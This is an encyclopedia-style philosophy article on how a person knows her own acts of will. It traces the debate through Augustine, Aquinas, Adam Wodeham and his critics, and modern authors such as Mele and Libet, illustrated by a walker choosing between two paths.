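# How an agent can know its own acts of will

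## What an act of will is, and what it would be to know one

A volition, or act of will, is an instance of willing, such as a person's choosing at a given moment to take one road rather than another. Philosophers have long treated volitions as mental events that come between thinking about what to do and doing it. Most have also supposed that people know of their own volitions in a way nobody else can. How they know is hard to explain, because an old and influential tradition assigns willing and knowing to different powers of the mind.

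A walker comes to a fork in a path, where the left branch runs through a wood and the right branch climbs over a hill. She stops, compares the two, decides to go left, and sets off. If someone asks her which way she has decided to go, she can answer at once, but it is a puzzle how she knows the answer.

### Intellect and will

Medieval philosophers explained actions like the walker's by two capacities of the soul. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Free Will*, the intellect is the capacity to cognize, and the will is the capacity that moves a person to act. Cognition (Latin *cognitio*) here covers any mental act by which something appears to the mind, from a bare apprehension of the left-hand path to the judgement that it is the shadier one. The will depends on the intellect for its options, since the walker cannot choose a path she has not noticed.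 Medieval writers knew that phrases like "the will chooses" were shorthand, and that the walker herself thinks and chooses through her intellect and will.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, argues in *Question Twenty-Two* (isidore.co's English text) that knowing and wanting belong to two different powers, because a thing can be related to the soul in two ways. It can be in the soul after the soul's own manner, as when the walker knows the wood and has something like a likeness of it in her. Or the soul can be inclined towards the thing as it exists in itself, as when she wants to walk in the actual wood. Being knowable consists in the first relation and being desirable in the second, so the powers differ in kind even when a person knows and wants the same thing. Aquinas compares this to a fire that both heats and lights the air near it, where the air's capacity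 to be heated is distinct from its capacity to be lit.

Aquinas also answers an objection to treating knowing and willing as acts of separate powers. The objector argues that a single power must know both white and sweet to tell them apart, so by the same reasoning, since a single person both knows and wills, a single power must do both. Aquinas replies that the cases are not parallel, because knowing white and knowing sweet are both knowing, while willing and knowing are acts of different kinds. His reply raises a difficulty about self-knowledge. If willing is not a kind of knowing, the walker does not seem to learn anything just by deciding, not even that she has decided.

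### What counts as a volition

Aquinas's *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will* places the will between the intellect and the outward action. Reason compares the options and draws a conclusion, and choice follows. Choice is in substance an act of the will, because it is a movement of the soul towards the good chosen. The English translation published by New Advent calls reason's conclusion a "decision", which invites confusion, since most people now use that word for the choice itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish *deciding that* an action is best, which produces a belief, from *deciding to* do it, which produces an intention. The walker might decide that the left path is better and still not take it. The judgment can also come after the choice, and *The Act of Choice* defends the view that this happens frequently. In the sense that matters for the puzzle,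 a decision is always a deciding-to, a volition that settles what the agent is to do.

Desire is the state people most easily mistake for volition. John Locke, in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, observed that a man might prefer flying to walking, yet nobody would say that he ever wills it. Locke defined volition as "an act of the mind knowingly exerting that dominion it takes itself to have" over some part of the person. The word "knowingly" makes awareness part of volition by definition, though that claim needs an argument. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *The Will*, turned Locke's observation into a test. People can desire anything, such as their children's happiness or a visit to Jupiter, but they can will only their own actions, and only those they believe to be in their power. Reid added cases in which people will something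 contrary to a desire: a thirsty man declines to drink, a judge condemns a criminal he would like to see live, and a patient swallows a medicine that disgusts him.

The American theologian Jonathan Edwards denied that will and desire ever conflict. Locke had described a man who, to oblige someone, tries to persuade a third person while hoping to fail. In *Concerning the Nature of the Will*, Edwards pointed out that the case involves two objects, the man's words and their effect. The man both wills and desires to utter the words; he desires that they fail and does not will that they succeed. This is a good answer to Locke's case, but it works less well against Reid's thirsty man, who wants to drink and wills not to, unless "desire" means whatever the man prefers on the whole. A person can also have desires before making up her mind. The walker may want both the shade of the wood and the view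 from the hill. Alfred Mele, in *Free Will and Science* (2011), notes that people who want two incompatible things often settle the matter by deciding, and they may still have the desire they decided against.

A volition is also distinct from a lasting intention. On Mele's account, deciding is the momentary mental action of forming an intention. A student who claims to have spent all night deciding on a major actually spent it deliberating, and decided at the end. The intention persists after the decision is over. The walker still intends to go left while she reties her boot and thinks about lunch. Some intentions come without any decision. In *Intention*, Mele (2005) gives the example of unlocking his office door in the morning. He intends to unlock it, but he does so out of habit, and nothing calls for a decision. A walker who takes the left branch every day may likewise intend to go left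 without having decided to.

Some philosophers reject this picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Thompson holds that to intend an act is to be already under way towards it, not to be in a static mental state. Shepherd's *Deciding as Intentional Action* (2014) reports that many philosophers treat decisions as momentary actions, but that Galen Strawson and Wayne Wu are drawn to seeing most decisions as things that happen to the agent when deliberation ends. Gilbert Ryle, in the twentieth century, doubted that volitions exist. His doubt would remove the puzzle, but Strawson and Wu's view would not, since the walker may or may not be aware of a passive event in her mind.

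Bodily movement is easier to separate from volition. Aquinas, in *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*, distinguishes the will's own act, willing, from the acts it commands, such as walking and speaking. Force can stop the legs but cannot affect the willing. If someone decides to take a step and a companion grabs her arm at that moment, she has made the decision without taking the step. Reid describes a man who is paralysed in his sleep and, when he wakes, tries to speak without knowing that he has lost the power of speech.

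Movement can also occur without choice. In his discussion of choice, Aquinas considers an objection about a hound that tracks a stag to a crossroads. The hound tries two of the roads by scent, finds nothing, and takes the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas denies that the hound chooses, because an animal's appetite is fixed on one thing by nature. Whether or not he is right about dogs, an onlooker who sees a creature turn left at a fork cannot tell from that alone whether it made a decision.

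Finally, there is the thing willed. Reid insists that every act of will has an object, and Edwards tries to say exactly what that object is when someone walks. He holds that the immediate object is the exertion of the legs and feet, and that arriving somewhere is a more remote one. However precisely we specify the object, it differs from the act of willing it, and the walker can know a great deal about the left-hand path and about legs without knowing that she has willed anything.

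Some modern authors use the word "volition" more narrowly. In *Volition*, Carl Ginet (2005) reserves it for the mental activity of exerting one's body at the present instant. He points out that a swimmer can decide all at once to do another length but cannot will the whole series of strokes all at once. The walker's decision is not a volition in this sense, but it is one in the older, wider sense that the medieval dispute requires.

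### Three claims that are hard to hold together

The understanding of a stone, Aquinas explains in *Question 87. How the intellectual soul knows itself and all within itself*, is one act, and the understanding that one understands a stone is another. An act of the first sort is a *direct act*: it is about something other than the agent's own mental acts. A *reflex act* is about another of the agent's own mental acts. (The word has nothing to do with knee-jerks.) The walker's decision to go left is a direct act, because it concerns where she is to go. Her thought that she has decided to go left is a reflex act, because it concerns the decision. The difficulty about how she comes by that thought can be put in three claims:

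- Agents normally know what they have decided.
- Knowing belongs to the intellect.
- A decision is an act of the will.

Each claim is plausible by itself. The walker's prompt answer supports the claim that agents know their decisions, as does Augustine's remark, which Aquinas quotes, "I understand that I will." According to an entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often credit agents with an immediate awareness of what they are doing and what they are aiming at. The claims about knowing and deciding restate the division between the two powers.

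The three claims do not contradict one another outright, either. The intellect knows about stones, which are not in the intellect, so it could know about decisions too. The difficulty is explaining how. An objector in Aquinas's text argues that the intellect knows only what is in some way present in it, and that an act of the will is in the will, which is a distinct power. People learn about stones through the senses, but a decision has no colour or sound. The walker could watch where her feet go, but she would then learn of her decision too late, and she would learn no more than her companion could by watching. Anyone considering the three claims must therefore either explain how the intellect becomes aware of what happens in the will or give up one of the claims.

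### What there is to know about a decision

"Knowing one's decision" can mean several things, and people who disagree about whether agents have such knowledge sometimes mean different things by it. The walker might know that a decision occurred (its *presence*), what she decided (its *content*), when she decided (its *time*), and what produced the decision (its *grounds*). She can know some of these without knowing the others.

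Grounds are probably the easiest to miss. Suppose the walker went left because the smell of woodsmoke drew her, but she never noticed the smell and would say that she wanted the shade. She is wrong about what produced her decision, but she is still right that she decided to go left. Mele makes the same point from his experience as a subject in an experiment on the timing of decisions. He silently said "now!" to himself and then flexed his wrist, but he experienced nothing as the immediate cause of saying it. He argues that an agent can be unaware of the causes of a decision without being unaware of the decision itself.

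An agent can be wrong about the time of an act of will while being right about its presence and content. The walker may be sure that she chose the left path and believe that she did so at the signpost, when in fact she had decided ten paces earlier. In the experiment Mele copied, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to report where a spot revolving around a clock face had been when they first became aware of the urge or decision to move. Their reports put that moment about 200 milliseconds before the muscle moved. Libet believed that people also misdate their sensations, and after correcting for this he changed the figure to 150 milliseconds. Someone could misdate a decision by that much, or by a good deal more, and still be right about having made it. The walker might also know exactly when she decided, because a church bell struck at that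 moment, and have no idea what made her choose the wood.

She would know the content of her decision but not its presence if she knew that she meant to go left but didn't realise that she had decided to. This can happen if she takes her intention for a product of habit, like Mele's intention to unlock his door, when she had actually stopped and chosen. The reverse case, knowing the presence but not the content, is easiest to imagine with a lapse of memory. A phone call might interrupt her at the fork, and afterwards she might remember making up her mind but not which way she chose. It is much less clear that she could be in this position at the moment of deciding, since it is hard to see what she would then be aware of.

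All four concern a decision the walker has already made. Predicting a decision is different. If she has gone left on nine of her last ten walks, she can reasonably expect, while still undecided at the fork, that she will go left today. A friend who knew her record could make the same prediction on the same evidence. In Mele's version, Ed is considering whether to answer an insult in kind. He wants to retaliate more than he wants to refrain, and he infers from his past behaviour that he probably will, but he has moral qualms and is still deliberating. Mele concludes that Ed is not settled on retaliating, despite his stronger desire and his prediction.

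Before the walker decides, there is also no decision for her to be aware of. Shepherd notes that people who deliberate usually intend to decide *what to do* rather than to decide on a particular option, and what they will decide stays open until they decide it. Borrowing from the philosopher Jenann Ismael, he compares this to trying to follow a trail of footprints that one's own feet are making.

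### The main answers

Aquinas held that an act of will is in a certain way also in the intellect, because the will and the intellect are powers of one soul. Adam Wodeham, a fourteenth-century English Franciscan, held that an act of will is itself a kind of cognition. On the opposing *intellect-only account*, the intellect is aware that an act of will is present, but the act itself apprehends nothing.

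Philosophers also disagree about what makes a mental act conscious. On a *higher-order account*, the walker's decision is conscious because a distinct mental act is about it, while on a *same-order account* no such act is needed. Some philosophers deny that agents are always aware of their volitions.

According to the *inference account*, agents learn of their decisions by interpreting evidence, such as their behaviour, feelings and inner speech. Those who appeal to *practical knowledge* hold that the walker knows she will go left because she has decided to, not because she has observed anything about herself.

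## How the intellect can know an act of the will: Augustine and Aquinas

Augustine (354–430), bishop of Hippo in North Africa, thought it beyond doubt that people know that they will things, and later writers set out to explain this certainty.

### Augustine on the certainty of willing

In *De Trinitate* (*On the Trinity*), Augustine observed that people disagreed about whether the mind was air, fire, the brain, blood or atoms, but that none of them doubted that they lived, remembered, understood and willed. He argued that nobody could doubt these things, because doubting involves them. A man who doubts is alive, remembers why he doubts, and wishes to be certain.

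The argument works better for life than for will. Nobody can doubt without being alive, but someone might doubt without caring whether he finds out. And even if every doubter wants certainty, his doubt proves only that he wills something. If the walker at the fork wonders whether she has decided to go left, it follows at most that she wants to know.

Later in the same work Augustine answered the Academics, sceptics who held that people can know nothing. If a man says "I will to be happy", Augustine thought, it would be impudent to suggest that he might be wrong. A man who wills not to be mistaken may be mistaken about other things, but not about willing this. The parallel with being alive is again imperfect, because anyone who makes a mistake must be alive but need not mind making mistakes. Augustine seems to rely on such wishes being obvious to the people who have them. Both examples are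 lasting wishes, not decisions made at a particular moment.

Augustine did make the claim about willing in general, writing, "I know that I will whatever I will." He comes closer to the walker's case in a passage from the *Confessions*, which appears in Augustine (2010), *On the Free Choice of the Will, On Grace and Free Choice*. He recalls that whenever he was willing or unwilling, he was completely certain that nobody but himself was willing or unwilling. He reports this as an experience, and most people would probably report the same.

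Augustine explained the certainty by saying that nothing is more present to the mind than itself. The mind thinks of absent things, such as fire, through images, but it needs no image to think of its own living and willing. This explanation is incomplete for anyone who, like Aquinas, divides the mind into powers, because a decision is present in the will, but the intellect is supposed to know it.

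### Three objections

Aquinas discusses the problem in the fourth article of question 87 of the *Summa Theologiae*, his textbook of theology. Each article opens with objections to the view he defends. The first objection here is the one about location, that the act of the will is not in the intellect.

The second objection relies on the principle that an act's object determines what kind of act it is. An act is one of seeing, for example, because it is directed at colour. The object of the will is the good and the object of the intellect is the true, so an act of the will seems to lie outside the intellect's range, as a sound lies outside the range of sight.

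The third objection cites Augustine himself, who wrote in the *Confessions* that we know the soul's affections by "certain notions", not by images, as we know bodies, or by their presence, as we know the arts. The objector argues that these notions cannot be anything, because the soul can contain only the essence of a thing or a likeness of it, and Augustine appears to have excluded both.

### The volition as an inclination

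Aquinas's own argument depends on his general theory of inclination. In Question Twenty-Two, in the text on isidore.co, he compares an arrow with a falling stone. The archer aims the arrow at the target without giving it any feature of its own that would carry it there. The stone, as Aquinas understood it, tends to fall because it is heavy. Heaviness is what he calls a *form*, roughly a feature that makes a thing what it is and determines how it tends to behave.

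An animal's inclinations follow from what it senses. A dog, for example, smells meat and goes towards it. A person can also be inclined towards something because she understands it to be good, and that inclination is an act of the will. Aquinas therefore defines an act of the will as "an inclination consequent on the form understood" (New Advent translation). For the walker, the form is the left-hand path as she thinks of it, as a shady way through the wood. If she had thought of it only as the longer way home, she might not have been inclined to take it.

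Next Aquinas claims that an inclination exists in its owner in a way that suits that owner. In a stone it exists naturally, in an animal "sensibly", and in a being with an intellect "intelligibly". To exist intelligibly is, roughly, to exist in the immaterial way that allows an intellect to grasp a thing. He adds the premise that an intelligent being understands whatever exists in it intelligibly. It follows that the walker understands her act of will.

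Aquinas replies that the objection about location would succeed if the will and the intellect belonged to different souls, but they are distinct powers rooted in one soul. He develops the point in *Question Ten* of *De Veritate*, an earlier set of disputed questions on truth. Strictly speaking, he argues, the soul, not the intellect, understands, and it does so by means of the intellect, just as a fire warms things by means of its heat. Nor do the intellect and the will have separate places in the body, as sight and hearing do. So what is in the will is already present to the soul that understands.

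Aquinas also says that one power is in a way the source of the other, and he uses this to answer the objection about notions. The affections are in the intellect as an effect is in its source, because the source "contains some notion of the thing caused". The walker's decision took its direction from her thought of the shady path, so that thought already contained an outline of the decision. This account explains what Augustine's "notions" are and why he contrasted affections with arts. In *Question Ten* Aquinas points out that a skill belongs to the intellect, and so produces both the acts that display it and the knowledge by which its owner recognises it. A disposition of the will produces only the acts, so the intellect has to supply the knowledge from its own notion of what such a disposition is.

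However, an outline of the effect in its cause is not enough for someone to know that the effect has occurred. An architect's plan contains a notion of the house, but nobody can tell from the plan whether the builders have finished. Similarly, the walker thought of the path as shady before she decided to take it, and she could have gone on thinking so without deciding anything. She may be able to learn the content of her decision from this thought, but she can't learn from it that she has made one.

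### How each power includes the other

Aquinas answers the remaining objection, about different objects, by saying that the true and the good differ in definition, but the true is something good and the good is something true. He explains this more fully in question 82, in CCEL's *Whether the will moves the intellect*. The intellect's object is being and truth in general, which includes volitions because they exist and there are truths about them. The will's object is the good in general, which includes understanding because it is a good that a person can want. The two powers therefore "include one another in their acts": the intellect understands that the will wills, and the will wills the intellect to understand.

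The intellect and the will also move each other in different ways. The intellect moves the will by presenting it with an end, as the thought of shade draws the walker to the wood. The will moves the intellect as an agent, for example when the walker makes herself stop and compare the paths. Aquinas compares the will in this role to a king who aims at the good of the whole country and directs governors who each look after only one city.

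This answers the objection about objects well, since it shows that an intellect can understand volitions, but it does not show that anyone has a special way of knowing her own. Aquinas remarks that the intellect understands the will's act just as it understands stone or wood. On that basis the walker's companion can understand her decision too, since it exists and there are truths about it. Only the claim that her will and her intellect belong to one soul can explain her advantage over him.

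### Knowing that one wills and knowing what willing is

Aquinas concludes that a person's intellect understands her will's act in two ways, because she knows that she wills and can also know the nature of willing. Earlier in question 87 he draws the same distinction for the mind as a whole. Socrates perceives that he has an intellectual soul because he perceives that he understands something, and this requires only the presence of his mind. He would need "a careful and subtle inquiry" to know what a soul is, and many who have tried this have gone wrong.

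Aquinas credits this distinction to Augustine, but Augustine did not always keep to it. In *De Trinitate* he argues that nobody properly knows a thing without knowing its substance, that the mind is certain of itself, and that the mind therefore cannot be air or fire, since it is not certain of being either. This inference is bad. A man can be certain that somebody is at the door without being certain that it is his brother, even if it is his brother. Because Aquinas keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart, he can hold that people may be sure that they make choices while disagreeing about what a choice is.

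Sometimes we cannot know that a thing is present without knowing what it is. In *Question Ten* Aquinas says that he could not know that he had chastity without knowing what chastity is, although many people know that they have a soul without knowing what a soul is. Volitions probably fall somewhere in between. To recognise that she has chosen a path, the walker does not need a theory of choice, but she does need some idea of how choosing a path differs from merely liking it.

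Aquinas also holds that a person can be certain of an act of will but unsure where it comes from. His example is charity, a love that God gives and that unites a person to God. A man can perceive with certainty that he loves his brother, but he cannot be certain that this love is charity, because natural love resembles it so closely. Unless God reveals the answer, he can only make a probable guess from signs, such as finding himself ready for spiritual work and hating evil.

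### Why the mind must first know something else

Aquinas thinks that people know their own minds only through knowing other things, because a thing is knowable only so far as it is actual, just as the eye sees only what is actually coloured, not what could be. The human intellect begins as a mere capacity to understand, so it has no activity to perceive until it thinks of something. A walker thinking about her path therefore first knows the path, then her act of thinking about it, and through that act her intellect.

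Adamson and Cory, in *Therese Cory on Self-Awareness in Albert and Aquinas*, illustrate the view with a frog that crashes through the door of a sealed, dark room. The light that comes in with the frog shows both the frog and the room. Aquinas's teacher, Albert the Great, thought that the mind always knows itself in a diffuse way, even when it is thinking of nothing else. Cory compares this to sunlight crossing empty space, which nobody sees until it strikes an object.

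Albert's view resembled that of the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created by God in mid-air, unable to see or hear, with his limbs spread so that he touches nothing. Avicenna held that this man would still know that he existed. According to *The Footprint of Avicenna's Flying Man in the Early Aquinas* (Cory, 2012), Aquinas accepted this kind of constant self-knowledge when he first wrote on the subject, in about 1252–54, but soon rejected it. By 1257–58 he held that the intellect perceives itself only in acts of knowing something else.

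Knowledge of willing depends on other knowledge in a second way, because an act of the will requires a prior thought. Aquinas avoids a regress by denying that every thought requires an earlier act of will. On his mature view, Avicenna's man would understand nothing, so he would will nothing and have no volition to know about. The walker does have the path in mind, and she does not have to turn her attention away from it to know her decision.

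### Whether belonging to one soul is enough

Aquinas cannot mean that a person knows everything that belongs to her soul, because he attributes growth and nutrition to the soul, and nobody perceives her own digestion merely by digesting. Lasting dispositions are a harder case, since some of them are in the intellect or the will. An objector in *Question Ten* argues that if having such a disposition were enough to know of it, people would always be thinking about all their dispositions. Aquinas agrees that having a disposition is not enough. He holds that a person learns of it from the acts it leads to.

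A volition is immaterial, unlike digestion, and it is actually occurring, unlike a disposition that nobody is exercising, so these cases do not refute him. But they show how much his argument depends on the premise that an intelligent being understands whatever exists in it intelligibly.

That premise cannot be quite right if understanding a mental act always means having another act about it. Aquinas holds that a reflex act is distinct from the act it is about, and that the series of such acts can continue without limit. But he calls the intellect infinite in this respect only *potentially*. Nobody completes the series, so anyone who thinks about a stone will have some last act of thinking that no further act is about, even though it exists in her just as intelligibly as the others do.

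One way to repair the premise is to say that a person can be aware of a mental act without a second act about it, a claim that became disputed in the following century. The other is to weaken the premise, so that she is only *able* to understand what exists in her intelligibly. *Question Ten* gives the weaker version some support. An objector there argues that the soul must understand itself because it is intelligibly present to itself, and Aquinas answers that it is present as something that can be understood. But he is talking about the soul, which he regards as less fully knowable than its acts, so the passage does not settle what he thought about volitions. If the weaker version is correct, the walker can know her decision in a way that her companion cannot, but she could also fail to notice it. Augustine's claim to know that he wills whatever he wills would then be too strong.

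### Choosing against one's judgement

Suppose the walker concludes that she ought to go left, because her knee is bad and the right-hand path is steep, but then she goes right. Her judgement contained the outline of a choice to go left. If her intellect knew her choice from its cause, it would wrongly conclude that she had chosen to go left.

Thomists (followers of Aquinas) can begin by arguing that the choice does have a source in the intellect. Hoffmann and Michon (2017), in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, explain that for Aquinas the will can pursue a thing only as good in some respect. An alcoholic, for example, may see overdrinking as good and abstinence as bad. The walker must likewise have seen something good in the hill, perhaps the view, and her choice followed from that thought rather than from her conclusion about her knee. This explains the content of her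 choice, but she had both thoughts and cannot tell from either which one she acted on.

Another Thomist answer is that the will always follows the intellect's *last* practical judgement. The Catholic Treasury Network compares the will to a driver who has to follow his headlights but decides which road they shine on. So if the walker goes right, her last judgement must have favoured going right, whatever she thought a minute earlier. This restores the match between judgement and choice, but it does not help her to know the choice. Since on this account the will decides which judgement is last, she would have to know what her will had done before she could tell that her deliberation was over.

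A better reply starts from Aquinas's distinction between what a person wills and whether she wills at all. Hoffmann and Michon report that in his later writings the intellect determines what she wills, but the will moves itself to act. They also argue that practical reasoning, as he understands it, does not force a conclusion on anyone, because a person can always revise a premise or add another. The extreme case is the angels who sinned, who Aquinas thought chose badly despite having great intelligence and no passions to mislead them. In *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, Hoffmann reads him as holding that every angel acted for a reason, but that nothing fully explains why some acted for a poor reason and others for a good one. So even an angel that knew its own reasons perfectly could not have inferred its choice from them.

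If that is right, the intellect must learn of a choice from the choice itself. Aquinas's comparison with an effect in its source explains why the intellect has a notion of what the will is doing. It need not also explain how the intellect finds out that the will has done it, because for that he can appeal to the volition, which belongs to the same soul and is actual, and therefore knowable, as soon as it occurs. In Question Twenty-Two he writes that when the intellect understands that the will is willing, it receives "the intelligible character of willing". The walker can then know that she has chosen the hill, against her own advice. But Aquinas does not explain how the intellect receives anything from an act that is not itself a kind of knowing, and Adam Wodeham would say that acts of will are a kind of knowing.

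## Whether a volition is itself a kind of knowledge: Wodeham and his critics

Adam Wodeham (c. 1295–1358) thought that every act of willing is itself a cognition of the thing willed. If he was right, the walker at the fork becomes aware of something just by deciding to go left, and Aquinas was wrong to treat willing and knowing as acts of different kinds. Several of Wodeham's contemporaries and successors rejected his conclusion but disagreed about where his argument fails.

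According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam de Wodeham* (2012), Wodeham studied in London under Walter Chatton and then under William of Ockham, whose *Summa logicae* he edited. He then went to Oxford, where he heard Richard FitzRalph lecture in 1328–29. By then English theologians had been asking for some years whether every volition is a cognition, and both Chatton and FitzRalph discussed the question before Wodeham did. Wodeham's argument comes from lectures he gave at Norwich, which survive in a single manuscript. He returned to the question in his Oxford lectures of the early 1330s, which scholars are still editing. The first volume of the critical edition, *Ordinatio oxoniensis in primum librum Sententiarum* (2025), covers only two questions.

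Wodeham did not have to explain how the intellect can know an act that takes place in a different power. Perler (2005) explains in *Emotions and Cognitions* that Ockham held the intellect and the will to be the same soul, called "intellect" when it thinks and "will" when it wills. Wodeham agreed, and unlike Ockham he thought that this soul also senses. A decision therefore occurs in the soul that understands. This removes the objection about location that Aquinas had to answer, but it does not make a decision a cognition, since a single soul might both think and will but be aware of things only by thinking.

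### What Wodeham claimed

Wodeham claimed that an act of will is itself a cognition, but a different one from the earlier thought of its object. He observed that people often apprehend things that they neither love nor hate. The walker, for example, might think about the wood all morning without wanting to go there, so her thought of the path and her decision to take it are distinct acts. The thought helps to cause the decision, but the will has to contribute too. Wodeham also held that love, when it arises naturally, requires an earlier cognition that is not itself love.

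Wodeham also held that a volition is normally an apprehension, not an assent. To apprehend something is to have it before the mind, while to assent is to judge that it is so, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a mental nod of approval. A stick half under water looks broken, and someone who sees it can apprehend the thought that it is broken without believing it. Wodeham argued that people can love a thing without forming any proposition about it, and that even if they form one, they need not accept or reject it. In Perler's illustration, a woman who meets an old friend can love her as a good person without affirming that she is good.

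Some acts of will do involve a judgement. A man who is glad that his enemy is dead must believe this, and he may be mistaken. Someone who simply loves her friend is neither correct nor mistaken, because nothing in her love is true or false.

The distinction between apprehension and judgement helps explain the walker who concludes that she ought to go left, to the wood, and then goes right, to the hill. If her decision were a judgement that the right-hand path is better, she would be contradicting herself. If it is only an apprehension, she can be attracted to the hill while still believing that the wood is the wiser choice. But the distinction also limits what she can learn from her decision, because apprehending the hill is not yet judging anything, including that she has chosen it.

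### The experience argument

Wodeham's argument has three premises:

- Every experience of an object is a cognition of that object.
- Every vital act is an experience of its object.
- Every volition is a vital act.

It follows that every volition is a cognition of its object. Wodeham drew the same conclusion about *nolitions*, acts of willing against something, such as the walker's refusal to climb the hill. He offered this as an opinion and said he was not asserting it.

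For Wodeham, the claim that every experience is a cognition is close to a definition. The theologian Peter Auriol had argued that to understand a thing is to have it appear to one, so an act counts as understanding exactly when it includes this appearing. Wodeham accepted this part of Auriol's account. When someone experiences a thing as present, he wrote, the experience is just the cognition by which the thing appears to her. He did not believe that the mind also contains a picture of the thing, because he thought the act alone was enough to make the thing appear.

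Wodeham's argument needs a narrower sense of "vital act" than the phrase suggests. If the term covered everything a living body does, it would include digestion, and the argument would fail. Auriol had already restricted it in a similar way, using it mainly for mental acts and excluding nutrition and growth. Wodeham counted acts of apprehension and appetite as vital, and he thought that only a "living form", or soul, could receive them. Hardly anyone would deny that a volition is a vital act in this sense.

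The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that every vital act is an experience of its object. Many medieval philosophers believed that the soul receives a likeness of a thing, called a *species*, before it performs any act concerning that thing, and that God gives some people lasting dispositions, such as charity. Wodeham defended the claim by saying that if we experience nothing through a volition, he could not see why it should count as a vital act any more than a species, such a disposition, or a colour. Nobody is aware of anything merely by having one of these. The walker, for example, keeps some likeness of the wood in her memory while she is asleep, but the wood does not appear to her then. Wodeham thought that if a volition differs from such things, the difference must be that the soul experiences something through it.

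An opponent could suggest another difference, that a volition is something the soul does, whereas a species or a disposition is something it has. Aquinas would add that a volition is an inclination. Wodeham foresaw this sort of answer and replied that a volition would then be a mere inclination, like that of a stone tending downwards "not knowing where it is carried". If so, a thing I love would please me no more than the ground pleases the stone.

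Aquinas had also compared willing with the fall of a stone, but this reply would not have persuaded him. On his account, the walker knows where she is going because her inclination comes from a thought, so the inclination does not have to supply that awareness too. To defeat this answer, Wodeham needed a case in which the inclination remains after the thought is gone.

### Willing with every thought removed

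Wodeham's contemporaries regarded a volition as a quality of the soul, and they generally held that God can preserve one quality without preserving any other. God could therefore preserve the walker's decision to go left while removing her thought of the path, her sight of the signpost and every other cognition. Wodeham insisted that she would still be exercising her will, because a soul that has a volition in it must will, just as a thing that has whiteness in it must be white.

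Wodeham then asked what willing would be like under the view he called "common", that an act of will is not a kind of apprehension. He said that people who willed without any apprehension would remain blind and would only love, "perceiving neither the act nor the object".

One could reply that a volition by its nature depends on a thought, so God could no more preserve it alone than he could preserve a smile without a face. Aquinas's definition of a volition as an inclination *consequent on* something understood might support this reply. But the definition may mean only that the inclination starts from a thought, and things often outlast what started them, as a ball keeps rolling after it is kicked.

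A defender of the common view could instead accept that the walker would will blindly if God took away all her thoughts. This involves no contradiction, and since God normally leaves people's thoughts in place, it may never have happened. The thought experiment does not refute this reply, but anyone who gives it must admit that willing contributes nothing to a person's awareness.

How hard this admission is to make probably depends on the kind of willing. Wodeham wrote about loving and being pleased, and it is hard to see how anyone could be pleased with something when nothing appears to her. Deciding can involve less feeling. The walker may settle on the left-hand path without feeling much about it, and it is easier to believe that such an event could occur unnoticed. Her decision must still have an object, since something has to make it a decision to go left rather than right. But having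 an object does not require awareness of it, since the address on an envelope picks out one house even though the envelope is aware of nothing.

The thought experiment also exposes a gap in Wodeham's position. If he is right, the walker whose other thoughts God has removed is still aware of going left, because her decision is a cognition of going left. But his argument does not show that she would be aware of *deciding* to go left. He holds that every vital act is an experience of its object, and the object of her decision is the walk, not the decision itself. Yet when he complained that we would not perceive "the act" on the common view, he implied that we would on his. He needed a further premise to support this, perhaps that nobody can experience anything without being aware of the experience.

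### Who held the intellect-only account

On the intellect-only account, a volition apprehends nothing, neither its object nor itself, and whatever awareness a person has of her volition comes from her intellect. Someone who holds this account denies that every vital act is an experience of its object. In the thought experiment, God has removed all of the intellect's activity, so on this account the walker would be aware of nothing, not even that she was willing or what she willed.

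Although Wodeham called the denial that volitions are apprehensions the common view, it is harder to find people who held both claims. Aquinas, who died half a century before the dispute began, seems to have held both, since he left it to the intellect to understand what the will does. Martin Pickavé, a historian of medieval philosophy, imagines his reply to Wodeham in History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps' *Martin Pickavé on Emotions in Medieval Philosophy*. Aquinas would find it strange to think of a desire as a simple urge. On this view, a desire has an object but gets it from the cognition that came before it, so the two acts have different roles.

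Ockham is another candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of the Emotions* quotes him as saying that a passion is "a form distinct from a cognition", and reports that he thought people come to know they love something by a separate act of knowing. Chatton fits the account less well, because he took awareness of an act to be embedded in the act itself.

Gregory of Rimini, an Augustinian friar who lectured in Paris in the 1340s, and Peter of Ailly, who wrote a treatise on the soul in about 1380, both rejected Wodeham's conclusion. Perler reports that they particularly disliked the idea that passions of the will are forms of apprehension. This commits them to denying that a volition is an apprehension of the thing willed. Perler attributes no theory of how a person notices her own volitions to either of them, and inferring one would be speculative. Peter drew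 on Gregory when he wrote about these passions, so their agreement is not independent.

The most explicit statement that volitions present nothing came much later, in 1659, when Thomas Bonarte, an English Jesuit and follower of Descartes, argued that cognition consists in *direction*. A cognition directs the person who has it to an object, as smoke directs someone to a fire. Bonarte added that nobody accustomed to clear concepts would attribute direction to volition, which belongs instead with "inclination and propensity". According to Lavender's *The Cartesian Origins of Intentionality* (2024), he held that all thought and sensation has direction and that nothing else does. He thus accepted the description of volition that Wodeham had presented as absurd.

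### Gregory's objection that the extra cognition is needless

Gregory complained that Wodeham posits more cognitions than he needs. By Wodeham's own account, the walker has already apprehended the left-hand path before she decides to take it. Gregory thought that her intellect provides a full cognition of the path, including whatever makes it seem good, and in Perler's summary the will simply adds an affective component. If her decision also apprehended the path, it would repeat a cognition she already has.

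The objection must have been irritating, because Wodeham had used the same kind of argument against his own teachers' generation. Ockham and John Duns Scotus, an earlier Franciscan, held that when a person sees something in front of her, her senses grasp it as present and then her intellect does too. Wodeham replied that the sensory act is enough and the intellectual one redundant. Gregory could fairly ask why one act is enough in that case but not in this one.

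Wodeham and Gregory both count two acts, the thought of the path and the decision to take it, and they disagree only about whether the decision is also a cognition. Strictly speaking, then, Wodeham does not add an entity. Gregory seems to have seen this, since he also said that Wodeham "superfluously posits something as a cognition". He objected to giving the decision a function that the thought had already served.

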